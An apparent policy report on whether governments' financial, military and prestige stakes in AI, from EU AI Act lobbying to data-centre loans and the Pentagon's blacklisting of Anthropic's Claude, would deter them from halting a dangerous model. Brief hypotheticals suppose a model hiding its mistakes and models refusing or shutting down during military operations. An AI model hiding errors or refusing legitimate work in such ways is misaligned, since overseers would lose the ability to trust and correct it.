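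The German company Aleph Alpha uses the phrase differently. It released a language model called Kolibri for public administration and industry under the slogan "sovereign AI made in Germany", as dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026). A ministry that already runs a model on its own servers has no more control over it if the model was made in Germany. The German origin may reassure buyers who trust German law, but it also appeals to pride. The slogan is the company's, so it shows what Aleph Alpha expects public buyers to like, and only indirectly what they want.

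Claims of world leadership also mix practical aims with prestige. The White House gives practical reasons for leading, such as setting standards and winning wars, and most of the Action Plan would serve a purpose even if nobody outside the government read it. The concern for prestige shows in the wording. In the plan's epigraph, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, although a lead is just as useful if other countries question it. The introduction compares AI with the space race, the standard example of a contest for prestige. In a White House collection of praise for the plan (archived by the American Presidency Project), one supporter calls it "our moonshot moment".

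Prestige could discourage or encourage a halt. A government that has told the world it is winning would find it embarrassing to switch off its best model in public, and might prefer to describe a halt as a technical delay. But if other states came to admire restraint, as happened to some extent with nuclear weapons, a halt could bring prestige. European officials hoped to win that kind of prestige by writing the first comprehensive AI law.

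### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the European rules

In late 2023, EU institutions were close to agreement on the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted it to include binding duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy opposed any such duties at a technical committee of the Council, where member governments negotiate. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a "sudden U-turn" under pressure from national AI companies.

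The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. They wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, as BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* recounts. Under their scheme, the ChatGPT app could have faced strict rules while GPT-4, the model inside it, did not.

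Regulating the applications of AI is a reasonable way to deal with many kinds of misuse, but it is poorly suited to misalignment, which can arise in training, before anyone has put the model to use. Rules that begin with the application would address the problem late and leave it to companies that had no part in the training.

The evidence that the governments were protecting national champions is circumstantial but fairly strong. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, points out that the German government enthusiastically backed Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch. Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before. TIME reported that both companies had argued against regulating foundation models. The explanation fits Italy less well, because it had no similarly prominent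 company to protect. A general fear of falling behind in AI may have been enough to motivate Italy, and may also have influenced France and Germany.

Parliament refused to give way. Axel Voss, a German member, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament was asking for anyway. The European Commission offered a compromise text, and in December negotiators reached a deal that made the duties binding. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. They must also document their models, except for free and open-source models that are not among the largest. Developers of the largest models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group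 if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that none of Mistral's models had reached at the time.

The Commission can fine developers who break the rules and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. Companies can still use codes of practice to show that they comply. France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point within about a month, though the EU has since revisited parts of the Act.

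They lost because the decision was not theirs alone. Parliament and most of the other member governments had no national AI champion to consider when they weighed the risks. If France had legislated by itself, Mistral might well have been free of binding duties. The governments were resisting paperwork and tests, and the dispute had little to do with any particular danger. Nobody was proposing to stop a model. The same governments would presumably resist a halt much harder, unless the evidence against the model was also much stronger than anything available in 2023.

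In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the previous figure, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Binding rules evidently did not deter investors. Samsung led the round, and several investors were public bodies or had public backing. Luxembourg became a shareholder, and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, increased its stake. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, as the European Commission's. The Commission therefore enforces the rules on general-purpose models while a fund it backs owns part of a company subject to them.

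This public stake is financially modest, because the entire round bought at most about a seventh of the company. The stake in prestige may be larger. Mistral still trails its American rivals, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, so Europe would not give up world leadership by stopping a Mistral model, but it would be stopping the company that lets it claim to be competing at all.

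Aleph Alpha gave up on frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. In September 2026, it signed an agreement to merge into the Canadian company Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023, when Berlin was opposing binding rules, was less than €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). A company evidently does not have to be large or profitable for a government to support it. Berlin was motivated in 2023 by the hope of having a German AI champion, and a government can have that hope for any promising model, including one that nobody uses yet.

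### Does dropping safety rules buy security?

In much of their official language, governments assume that removing safety rules makes a country safer, because speed matters more than caution. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it on its own terms. The argument holds only if leads in AI last, rules slow developers substantially, and the added speed helps national security more than the lost safeguards would have.

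Abiri rejects each of these assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards for speed gains a lead that doesn't last. Good rules can also help an industry by removing uncertainty about liability, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.

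Deregulation weakens security by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term and spreading the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, it encourages states to deploy AGI they cannot control. If every major power removes its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them end up less safe.

A defender of the race can reply that a small gap on current tests is weak evidence about the lead that matters. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly instead of shrinking, as Hendrycks and colleagues worry. Abiri's evidence about the cost of rules is also mainly about well-designed ones, and much of the research behind it comes from environmental law. It supports testing and reporting requirements, but it does not show that a halt would cost little, and a halt of any length would cost more than a reporting requirement.

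Short leads complicate the arguments for both racing and pausing. If leads last only months, racing gains little, but a front-runner also cannot pause for long without losing its lead. A country that paused and fell behind could still expect to catch up fairly soon. Short leads therefore weaken the fear of permanent defeat, which is what makes a halt look so dangerous to officials.

Abiri's critique may have little effect on policy even if it is right. Abiri thinks the belief persists because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. If so, officials adopted the belief for reasons other than evidence, so better evidence will not make them drop it.

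### Why statements are weak evidence of motive

Politicians tell audiences what they want to hear. In the Action Plan, the White House promises American workers that AI will complement their work, not replace it. A few pages later, it tells the Defense Department to hand automated workflows to AI permanently. In Paris, Vance spoke to foreign leaders whose technology rules the administration wanted to loosen, and to technology executives who would enjoy hearing him call for looser rules. Neither audience would have welcomed a careful account of when the United States might stop a model. Trump's language about AI risk shifted several times in autumn 2026.

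Companies also help to write official documents. The White House invited public comments before drafting the plan. OpenAI's submission warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records, and Google's said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Submissions carried a notice that the government could reuse their contents "without attribution", so a reader of the finished plan cannot tell which phrases came from corporate lobbying. The notice appears even on *Strategic AI Action Plan for Sustaining U.S. AI Dominance* (Plummer, 2025), a college student's submission.

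The social ties are also close. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the *All-In* podcast hosted the plan's launch with the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology investors and members of Congress. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, co-hosts the podcast. Jacob Helberg, a founder of the forum, had advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, while sitting on the commission that called for a Manhattan Project.

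The officials may have been sincere, but race language would appear in these documents whether or not officials would refuse to stop a dangerous model. The White House's July 2025 plan was a poor guide to the administration's later behaviour in at least one respect. It left release decisions to developers, but in June 2026 the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models.

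A statement is better evidence of a speaker's views when it works against their purpose or requires them to give something up. The White House had no promotional reason to admit that engineers cannot explain their models' outputs, so it probably believes this. Kuiken's reply about American democracy is also more informative than a prepared speech, because it answered a direct question about losing control. The European episode is better evidence than either, because France, Germany and Italy put the whole AI Act at risk to keep binding rules off foundation models, then accepted those rules when the alternative was no Act.

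## Public money, land, permits and power for AI data centres

Budgets, leases and permits record what a government has committed, so they are better evidence than speeches. But the amount a government spends on AI can be very different from the amount it would lose by stopping a model. A grant paid last year is spent whether or not the model runs, while a loan guarantee that has cost nothing so far could cost billions if the borrower defaults.

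### What each kind of support puts at risk

Most public support goes to data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models, and to the power plants that supply them. The table covers the case in which a government halts one company's model for a year.

| Support | What the government provides | What the halt costs the treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash the builder keeps | Nothing more |
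| Loan | Cash the builder repays | Nothing if the borrower keeps paying, up to the whole balance if it fails |
| Guarantee | A promise to repay the lender if the builder cannot | The same as a loan, though the government has paid nothing until then |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy power or computing | Payments for capacity that it may or may not still need |
| Tax relief | Lower taxes on equipment or profits | Nothing more, apart from tax on the company's lost profits |
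| Public land | A site, usually leased | Rent, if the tenant fails |
| Faster permits | Time | Nothing |
| Power plants and grid | Loans, or costs spread over all customers | Little if the data centre must pay for power it does not use |
| Diplomatic backing abroad | Export licences and political support | No money, but possibly a quarrel with the host country |

A halt to AI development would threaten the treasury mainly through loans and guarantees, and those would cost it money only if the halt bankrupted a borrower. Tax relief can be expensive without giving a government much of a financial stake in continued development. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the legislature's audit commission, but a halt would not increase that cost and might reduce it if companies bought fewer chips.

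Local governments have a different interest because they collect taxes from the finished buildings. OpenAI (2026) expects a campus it will lease in Ohio to generate hundreds of millions of dollars in state and local taxes over its lifetime, with the property taxes going mainly to schools. A county that has budgeted for this money would object if the data centre sat empty, but it has no reason to care which model runs there.

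### Who pays for the American buildout

President Trump launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. He promised to use emergency declarations to speed up construction. The federal government put no money into the project, but the government of Abu Dhabi helped to pay for it through MGX, an investment fund it backs. OpenAI's announcement named MGX as one of the first shareholders, along with SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle.

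In July 2025, Trump signed the order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the factories and power lines that serve them. It directs the commerce secretary to start a programme of financial support that "could include" loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments. The order names no sum, and any money depends on Congress.

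The order also directs agencies to presume that they lack substantial control over a project if federal aid covers less than half its cost. This exempts such aid from environmental review and shows how little say the administration wanted in return for its money. The order revoked an earlier one, signed by President Biden six months before, under which companies on federal sites would have helped the government evaluate the security risks of models developed there.

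Federal land is the most visible contribution. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later, *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) announced that the contractor Amentum would negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. (A gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes.)

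The largest project is the Ohio campus, partly on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for weapons during the Cold War. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing it, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reports that building it may require a $250 billion loan and that chips could bring the total to more than $500 billion. The Department of Energy (2026) is leasing land to the project, and SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of power lines and for a faster clean-up of the site. If the project collapsed, the department would lose a tenant and a contributor to the clean-up, on which the United States has already spent billions of dollars (Reuters, 2026).

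The largest public contribution to the Ohio campus comes from Japan, which is to provide $33.3 billion for gas-fired power plants there as part of the $550 billion of investment it promised in a trade deal with the United States. If an American halt ruined the project, Japan could therefore lose more money than the United States. But the plants will connect to the local grid, so they could sell electricity to other customers.

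The US government lends more freely for electricity than for data centres. In June 2026, the Energy Department offered $17.5 billion in loans to help build ten large nuclear reactors (Walton, 2026, *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*). In July, it completed a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). In October, it announced $10.1 billion in loans to the power companies Constellation and Alliant (Walton, 2026, *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*). These loans total about $31 billion, some of it still conditional. Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects* reports that the department has roughly $250 billion to lend.

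American data centres are mostly a private investment that the state supports, and private commitments are far larger than the federal energy loans. Oracle's five-year computing contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion, according to Scott (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. That is nearly ten times the three rounds of energy lending. *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Oracle is financing its side by selling shares and bonds and by borrowing from suppliers. Meta has promised to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. The federal loans go to power companies, which must repay them and can sell their electricity to factories and households as well as data centres.

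The Genesis Mission gives the government a more direct interest in the models themselves. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform where AI systems would help with research. The next month, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A general halt would harm laboratories that build their work around AI. A halt to one company's model would harm them much less, because they could use another supplier.

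### Making data centres pay for their own power

Data centres can expose the public to higher electricity bills. If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that later closes or cuts its power use, the utility still has to pay for the plant and may raise other customers' bills to do so.

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised at the White House to supply or buy new power for their data centres, cover the necessary grid upgrades, and pay "whether they use the electricity or not", according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The administration wanted to make data centres more popular, but if the companies keep the pledge, a government could also idle a data centre without angering households with higher bills.

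The promise is not legally enforceable. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (2026) reports that 23 governors and 187 utilities and data-centre developers had also signed it by July. It had done little to lower bills by then. Oregon has a binding law, under which its largest utility raised data centres' bills by 30% and cut households' bills by 1.3%. Even a binding contract offers little protection if the company goes bankrupt.

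Congress went further on 1 December 2026, when the House voted 249–176 to send Trump the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approval of large energy projects (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). The bill would also direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and grid upgrades. One sponsor's office expects the data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over a decade, some $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

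Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the law a covert bailout, meaning one that helps companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. They are right that faster permits are valuable to the industry, but a law that makes data centres pay more towards the grid also reduces what the public would lose if those centres stopped running, which is the opposite of what a bailout does.

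### Where governments pay a larger share

European governments are paying a larger share of a much smaller buildout. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that many users would share, for about €30 billion. That is less than a tenth of the possible cost of the Ohio campus. Public funds would cover part of the €30 billion, and private partners the rest. If the public share were a third, European taxpayers would have €10 billion invested across the seven centres. The centres could still serve researchers and other companies if one developer's model were halted.

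Britain relies more on planning and electricity. In January 2025, the government announced AI Growth Zones, with the first site at Culham, near Oxford. The zones offer developers faster planning decisions and help with connecting to the grid. In November 2025, ministers added electricity discounts for zones in Scotland and northern England. Because the discounts apply to each unit of power used, a halt would reduce their cost. Ministers would still have to explain why a project they had presented as local regeneration was idle.

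Gulf governments take on much more of the risk and stand to lose large sums if their data centres lack customers. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. G42, a state-linked company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, is building it, and OpenAI plans to use part of it. Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

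The US government supports AI data centres in the Gulf by allowing companies there to buy advanced chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The licences cost the US treasury nothing and give American officials some power over what happens at the sites. They also create a diplomatic reason not to order a halt to a model, because doing so would disappoint allies who had built data centres to run it. Those allies might then look for a supplier whose service the US could not cut off.

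Besides financing power plants in Ohio, Japan has subsidised computing centres run by domestic companies such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank, partly so that Japanese developers can train models without relying on American clouds. These investments would give Japan conflicting interests in a dispute over an American model, because a halt might reduce the return on the Ohio project while bringing customers to data centres in Japan. China also subsidises computing, alongside much tighter political control.

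### A data centre with a public guarantee

Suppose a data centre owes a bank $8 billion and pays it $900 million a year. An AI company rents the building and its chips, which earns the owner $1.2 billion a year after running costs and leaves $300 million after the bank is paid. The government, which has guaranteed the payments to the bank, then halts the AI company's best model for a year.

| | The tenant keeps paying | The tenant fails, and a new one moves in after three months at 70% of the rent | The tenant fails, and nobody else wants the space |
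|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $1.2 billion | $630 million | $0 |
| Owner's lost income | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Paid by the government | $0 | $270 million | $900 million |
| Lost by the bank | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the AI company can pay its rent from other products, it bears the whole loss. It can use the idle chips to run its older models, train a safer one or investigate what was wrong with the halted one. If the company fails but demand for computing is strong, the government pays $270 million. Even in the worst year shown, it pays $900 million, which is about an hour of US government spending.

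The cost grows if the space stays empty. Suppose the owner gives up, the site sells for $3 billion and the government covers the other $5 billion of the loan. A hundred such failures would cost the government $500 billion. Losses on that scale could happen if a government stopped all frontier training, or if one halt convinced investors the industry had no future, but stopping a single model is unlikely to cause them.

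The bank loses nothing in any of these cases, so it has no financial reason to lobby against the halt or to ask beforehand whether the tenant's models are safe. Under a guarantee, the government bears the loss instead, so it is the one with a reason to be cautious.

In Ohio, a private company, Nvidia, has taken on a similar risk. It has agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying rent, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). Nvidia would pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value of the lease and the proceeds from a new tenant or a sale, and OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that amount. Halting a model would not by itself trigger the guarantee. OpenAI starts paying rent only when parts of the campus are ready, and the first should be ready in 2028, so a halt in 2027 would not leave it paying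 for idle space there.

### Does public support make a government reluctant to stop a model?

The explicit sums give a government little reason not to halt a single model. Other developers could use the computing capacity, and the treasury loses money only if a borrower or tenant fails. The sums matter more in an industry-wide halt, because no other developer could then take over the chips.

The government may also be exposed to losses that do not appear in any budget. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) traces AI debt to private credit companies whose parent firms also own life insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. These funds collect the money from other insurers, many of which can deduct it from their state taxes. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer add that in the summer of 2026 financial regulators exempted some data-centre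 debt from rules on packaging and selling loans, which makes it easier for risky debt to spread through the financial system.

Horowitz (2026), writing from the political right in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, fears that Washington is coming to treat data centres as "too big to fail". If officials do see them that way, they might avoid a halt because it could harm banks and pensions, even where the treasury has guaranteed nothing. Their worry about a market panic would be much the same whether or not the government had sponsored the data centres.

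The American government probably has more political standing than money at stake. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thanked Trump for "supporting our companies instead of fighting with them", and other executives gave the president credit for their investments (White House, *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance*, 2025). A president who takes credit for hundreds of billions of dollars of private spending can be embarrassed when it goes wrong, even if he risked no public money. This gives officials a reason to keep the industry growing, but a weaker reason to protect any one model, particularly if a competitor has another almost as good.

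Sponsorship also gives governments ways to restrain developers. The Ohio campus is the first AI data centre in FAST-41, a scheme that coordinates federal reviews and sets a public timetable for them, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The scheme does not waive environmental laws, and in July 2026 Ohio's environmental agency found one of the project's water filings incomplete and asked for more information. Under an agreement, the campus will also reduce its use of grid power or supply backup power in emergencies. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new data centres when electricity runs dangerously short.

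These powers apply to buildings and electricity, so they are poorly suited to stopping a particular model. Refusing a permit might delay models that a company plans to train in three years, but it would not affect a finished model, which can run elsewhere. Cutting the power would stop every model on the site, including ones that hospitals use. Officials could do better by writing safety conditions into land leases and loans before signing them, as Biden's order tried to do. A phased lease like the one planned at Savannah River would give them more chances to insist on such conditions.

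State and local governments have been more willing than the federal government to turn data centres away. Seattle and the state of New York have temporarily banned new ones, and data centres became an issue in 2026 midterm races across the country. Residents complain about electricity prices, water and noise. The watchdog for the largest American power market blames data centres for a 75.5% rise in power costs there. Trump answered reluctant communities with the same argument used for racing China, that "if you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it".

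The bans show that politicians will give up AI investment when it harms their own voters in ways those voters can see. They are poor evidence of how politicians would respond to misalignment, because none of these complaints is about it. A president who halted a dangerous model might have more public support than the White House celebrations suggest, but many people who oppose a data centre next door would be satisfied if the company built it in another state.

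## Defence and intelligence agencies as customers

A government that halts a model loses little of its investment in data centres, but it loses the use of the model. That loss could be greatest for armed forces and spy agencies, which use frontier models to sort intelligence and help find targets.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before committing to it. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks by itself. The Pentagon could spend much less than the maximum, and even the full $800 million would be under a tenth of one per cent of a year's US defence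 budget, but the military could still depend on technology it spends little on.

### What it means to depend on a model

How much an agency depends on a model is determined by what would stop working without it, how long the interruption would last, and what could replace it. These can differ greatly between one supplier's model and frontier AI in general.

Suppose an intelligence office receives 1,000 intercepted documents a day and uses a model to summarise them all. Without the model, its staff can handle 200 a day. If the office loses its supplier, it needs four months to install another company's model, which can handle 900 a day. Over the first year it misses about 120,000 documents, most of them in those four months. If the government halts every frontier model and no older one will do, the office misses 292,000 documents a year, with no end date. If the government halts only the supplier's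 next model, the office keeps its current one and misses nothing, even if the next model would have beaten every rival's.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's attempt to get rid of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is the best evidence of how much a security agency depends on a supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Officials evidently did not mind these limits at first, since they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months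 of vetting.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

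The point about reliability is a developer's warning about its own model's behaviour, so it is relevant to whether a government would listen to such warnings. The Pentagon answered that officials, rather than a supplier, should decide what the armed forces do within the law. This is a reasonable view of who should be in charge, but it does not mean that officials had judged Claude ready to kill people without supervision or planned to use it that way.

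On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

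The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the other that it is too valuable to do without. The threat to compel supply is more worrying for anyone who hopes that developers will restrain themselves, because a government that would use the law to override a company's limits might also use it to keep a model in service after its maker wanted to withdraw it.

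Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, who had just written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

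Within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI had signed a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after protests inside and outside the company. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". But if they had any force, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

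### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the first law. The Pentagon had said it feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic has no means of doing so. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what staff type into it.

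If testers discovered a dangerous flaw in a copy of Claude on a classified network, the Pentagon would have to switch it off, because Anthropic could not.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law behind it defines supply-chain risk more broadly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic could not reach into an installed model, but said that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

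Schemes like Barnett's would leave existing models running. The amber remark poses a problem for them, because the Pentagon and two federal judges evidently think that a military customer also needs the next version.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. That day, Morse predicted that it would agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

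The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at a hearing in Washington in May that "the model is still unpredictable". In the September opinion, he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

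The Pentagon removed a leading model over a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and a court allowed it, so officials do not always wait for overwhelming evidence. But the danger they acted on was that a model might refuse to do its job. The same unpredictability is a reason to worry that a model might do something nobody asked for. Acting on that worry would have meant removing other suppliers' models too, but the Pentagon bought more of them.

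### How long it took to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it at once, the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on it. Either these agencies had not yet built much around Claude, or they feared the president more than the disruption. (Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, five months before she struck it down.)

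The armed forces took much longer. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the Pentagon used Claude in the war. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (Capital Brief) cites sources who told The Washington Post that Claude remained a key part of the campaign.

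In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon missed its target of removing Claude by the end of August because so many systems contained it. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the removal was complete, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

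The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to replace one supplier, and the change was manageable because it kept using the old model while it installed the new ones. A government that stopped a model for misalignment could not do the same, because six more months of use would defeat the purpose. Without a four-month overlap, the office in the earlier example would leave 96,000 more documents unread, so an abrupt halt would be far more disruptive than the Pentagon's transition.

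The episode is also little guide to how the Pentagon would manage without frontier AI, because its staff moved from one company's frontier models to those of three others. In December 2025 the Pentagon had already opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its own personnel, with Google's Gemini, and it later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but the amount of work that needs some frontier model keeps growing.

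A halt aimed at one company's model would then disrupt the Pentagon's work fairly little. But other companies' models might have the same misalignment problem. If Claude hid its mistakes because of a training method that every developer uses, the replacements would probably hide theirs too, and officials would have to choose between a flawed model and none.

### Mythos and the directive of 5 June

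The Pentagon could give up Claude because competitors had comparable models. Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, was harder to match. It was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use it, so they could repair their own systems.

While suing the government, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos and offered it to agencies. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US networks, had begun to deploy it. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) added that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose head had declared Anthropic a threat, but the agency was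 apparently relying on the company.

One explanation is that agencies gave up only what they could replace. That would make a halt harder to achieve, since a model that outperforms its rivals is the hardest to replace. But the evidence comes from unconfirmed reports, and there are more mundane explanations. Lin's injunction had suspended the ban across the government, and the administration was divided over Anthropic. A top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lutnick's department had barred foreign nationals from a newer version of Mythos on 12 June, then partly relented two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

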